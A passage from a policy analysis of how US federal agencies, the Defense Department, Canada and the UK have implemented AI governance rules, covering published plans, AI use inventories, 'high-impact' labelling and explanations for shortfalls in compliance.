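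Wang, Suzgun and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates*, found that 30 of 35 large agencies (86%) had published a plan or statement by October 20, 2024. All 24 major agencies had done so, 19 of them on time. The 86% rate was much higher than in an earlier count, five of 41 (12%), but that count included smaller agencies. With smaller agencies included, the 2024 figure was 55 of 86 (64%).

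The plans were weaker on specifics. Of the 42 agencies that published a plan, 37 mentioned an AI governance body, including 13 that didn't have to set one up, but only 25 had written internal guidance on generative AI. Fourteen had set up safeguards for it, and nine explained how those safeguards worked in practice.

The Small Business Administration's practice has lagged behind its plan. All 24 major agencies, including the SBA, mentioned a governance body in their 2024 plans. But in September 2026 the SBA's inspector general concluded that it needed an AI governance board, according to *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (Bracken, 2026). The agency may have set up a board that lapsed, or it may never have set one up. MeriTalk reported that GAO also found the agency had published no AI inventories from 2021 through 2024. Its first, published in March 2026, listed seven uses, all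 at an early stage.

### The latest inventories and the "high-impact" label

President Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, and OMB then issued two new memoranda on using and buying AI. Agencies still had to publish inventories of their AI uses because Congress had written that requirement into law in 2022. By September 2025, GAO had identified 94 AI-related requirements in federal laws, executive orders and guidance.

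Agencies now disclose much more AI use than they did in 2022. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports that about 40 agencies listed some 3,600 uses for 2025. Some of the increase came from better reporting. NASA's count rose from 18 to 425, mainly because it added research projects it had previously left out.

The inventories also mark which uses are "high-impact". In April 2026, agencies had to apply minimum risk management practices to certain high-impact uses or end those uses. Around that time, several agencies edited their inventories, and some removed the high-impact label from particular uses.

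Agencies classified about 430 of their listed AI uses, or 12%, as high-impact. They presumed another 110 to be high-impact but then decided that they weren't, often because the AI was not the "principal basis" for a decision. For example, if software scores benefit claims for likely fraud and an official makes the final decision, the agency could say that the official's judgment is the principal basis, even if the official nearly always follows the score.

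Some of these changes may correct earlier mistakes. But agencies decide for themselves whether the strictest rules apply to them, as employers do under New York City's hiring law. A researcher who counted only uses with the label would overestimate compliance.

An inventory can also meet the requirements without providing much detail. GAO found that the Department of Homeland Security's January 2026 inventory had the required information, but EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* notes that the entries contain little information about how well immigration enforcement tools perform. A former White House adviser told FedScoop that the Department of Veterans Affairs described its safeguards in more detail in 2024 than in 2025.

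### The Defense Department as an early adopter

The Defense Department adopted its principles ten months before civilian agencies received theirs. In 2022 it turned them into a plan with 64 tasks, or "lines of effort". By April 2026, about four years later, 29 of the tasks (45%) were still unfinished, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), which summarizes GAO's October report.

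The department's coordinating council for Responsible AI did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and it still has no charter. Officials in four parts of the department told GAO that during the gap they had run into problems the council could have helped with. Air Force officials, for example, were building their own oversight structure and had trouble finding out what others were doing. The division in charge of the program had filled three of its ten authorized positions by February 2026, and officials thought they were unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganization.

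In the summer of 2025, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) asked ten parts of the Department of Defense about one AI use each. According to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases*, nine had set up an oversight body or begun to. But four said that none of the requirements for their chosen system matched the department's Responsible AI tenets, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's outputs. The department had reported 378 AI uses, so these ten cases can't show how common such problems are.

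These figures can't be compared directly with those for civilian agencies. The 55% comes from the department's own records, while Lawrence and colleagues counted only what they could confirm from public sources. The department also set its own tasks, which may have been harder or easier than those the White House gave civilian agencies. The department was exempt from the 2020 order and remains outside the public inventories, so early and late adopters can't be compared on a shared requirement.

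### Canada and the United Kingdom

Canada adopted a binding rule early. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making dates from 2019 and took full effect in April 2020. Before a federal department uses a new system to make or support decisions about people, it must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire that places the system on one of four levels. Higher levels require more safeguards, such as outside review and a human making the final decision. The department must publish the assessment's result.

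By spring 2024 departments had published only around 20 assessments. That April, Joanna Redden of Western University and her colleagues released a register of just over 300 automated tools in the Canadian government. Outsiders couldn't calculate a compliance rate from these figures, because the directive doesn't cover older systems or tools that play no part in decisions about people, and nobody had published a list of the systems that needed an assessment.

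In November 2021 the United Kingdom introduced the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a voluntary template for describing an algorithmic tool, its purpose and its risks. Public bodies published fewer than ten records in the first two years. In February 2024 the government announced that the standard would become mandatory for central departments.

Little changed for most of that year. In late November the press reported that departments had registered nothing under the new requirement, and a batch of records followed within weeks. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee counted 33 records by January 2025. A 2023 National Audit Office survey had found that 32 of 87 government bodies were already using AI, some of them with several tools. As in Canada, no one knew how many records were due.

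The British figures suggest that making a rule mandatory leads agencies to publish more, though perhaps only once somebody checks. But departments may have been preparing the records before the press coverage, and they were also using more AI by then.

### Why agencies fell short

Lawrence and colleagues mainly blame a lack of administrative capacity, meaning the staff, expertise and leadership to carry out a policy. They cite an estimate that fewer than 2% of new machine learning PhDs went into government in 2020, while 60% went into industry. Larger agencies did better on the inventories, which fits this explanation. In the 2024 plans, agencies complained of too little money and expertise, and the Department of Commerce called AI governance "broadly unfunded".

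Agencies' complaints about small budgets are weak evidence that money held them back, because an agency that wants a bigger budget has a reason to complain. Publication also improved sharply between 2022 and 2024, even though Wang and colleagues found that about two-thirds of agencies hadn't specifically asked for AI funding in their 2025 budget requests. Among publicly named chief AI officers, 89% already had another senior job. An agency that can comply by adding a title to somebody's existing job probably wasn't held back mainly by money, at least in publishing a plan.

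Clearer responsibility explains more of that improvement. The 2019 order did not list the agencies that had to publish plans, and when Lawrence and colleagues asked a member of the responsible committee, they got no answer. The 2024 instructions provided for a named official in each agency, a template and a deadline. Definitions remained a problem, since the Treasury complained that federal guidance on what counts as AI kept changing. But attention to AI also grew enormously after ChatGPT came out, so clearer instructions may not explain all of the improvement.

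Clear instructions weren't enough, either. The AI in Government Act gave OMB and the government's personnel office specific tasks with deadlines, such as creating a job category for AI specialists. By November 2022, they had met none of the Act's four requirements with deadlines. OMB also issued its guidance under the 2019 order about 16 months late. Everyone knew who was responsible, so a lack of staff or a low priority explains these delays better than confusion over roles.

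Agencies may also have ignored the 2020 order because they expected the next president to drop it. Lawrence and colleagues mention this possibility, and their figures are consistent with it. They could confirm implementation of only 13% of the requirements in that order, which Trump issued weeks before leaving office, compared with 39% for the order he had issued almost two years earlier. But agencies had also had more time to implement the older one.

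Symbolic adoption, in which an agency publishes a document mainly for appearances, is hard to tell apart from a lack of capacity, because both would lead an agency to write a plan and then neglect the expensive work of testing and monitoring. Failures to take inexpensive steps are more informative. Customs and Border Protection could have added its facial recognition system to the inventory in a few lines, so a shortage of money doesn't explain the omission. Secrecy doesn't explain it either, because the agency had already publicized the system. Poor coordination or confusion about the rules seems more likely.

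Agencies' reactions to criticism are also informative. After Lawrence and colleagues released their first findings in December 2022, at least eight agencies published an inventory or an explanation, including the Treasury and the Department of Transportation. If they could do this within months, they probably could have done it earlier, which suggests that the inventory had been a low priority. (Congress made the inventories a legal duty that same month, so the researchers can't claim all the credit.)

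The Defense Department is the best evidence that an agency's capacity to follow its AI principles is partly a choice. It proposed a budget of $435 million for its chief AI office in 2025, while other agencies that requested money for their AI officers asked for an average of $270,000. Yet the office left seven of its ten Responsible AI positions empty. The department completed a fuller AI strategy that GAO had recommended, but told GAO it needed more money to finish defining its AI workforce. A department with these resources could presumably have paid for seven more people if it had considered their work urgent.

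Giving some agencies extra staff for AI oversight would directly test whether they had lacked capacity or their principles were symbolic. If they had lacked capacity, they should start testing and monitoring more systems, whereas if their principles were symbolic, the new staff would mostly produce more documents. Independent reviewers could also reclassify a sample of the 110 uses that agencies decided weren't high-impact. If the reviewers judged most of them high-impact, honest confusion would be a poor explanation, because the agencies' errors would all have spared them work.

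### Whether early principles predicted anything

Among civilian agencies, the Department of Health and Human Services looks like a good example of an early adopter that complied. It published an AI strategy and a guide to trustworthy AI in 2021. By late 2022 it had the most thorough of the five regulatory plans, which listed 11 laws that gave it some authority over AI and four planned regulatory actions. It has also reported more AI uses than any other agency for two years in a row.

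But the department is also very large, and its work on medical devices gave it reasons to understand AI regulation regardless of its principles. Despite its early documents, it labeled few of its AI uses high-impact, which FedScoop found surprising for an agency responsible for public health.

Other cases don't show a clear pattern. Veterans Affairs published an AI strategy in 2021 and was one of the five agencies with a regulatory plan. The research branch of Homeland Security published a strategy the same year, but the department had no regulatory plan by late 2022 and left the border agency's facial recognition system out of its inventory. The Defense Department had principles before any of them but let its council lapse.

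Capacity therefore looks like a better predictor of publication than early principles do, although nobody has tested the two together. The 24 major agencies would be a reasonable sample. Researchers could record when each first voluntarily published AI principles or a strategy, then compare the completeness of later inventories among agencies with similar budgets and technical staffing. They could also use GAO's audits of particular systems, which depend less on what an agency chooses to publish.
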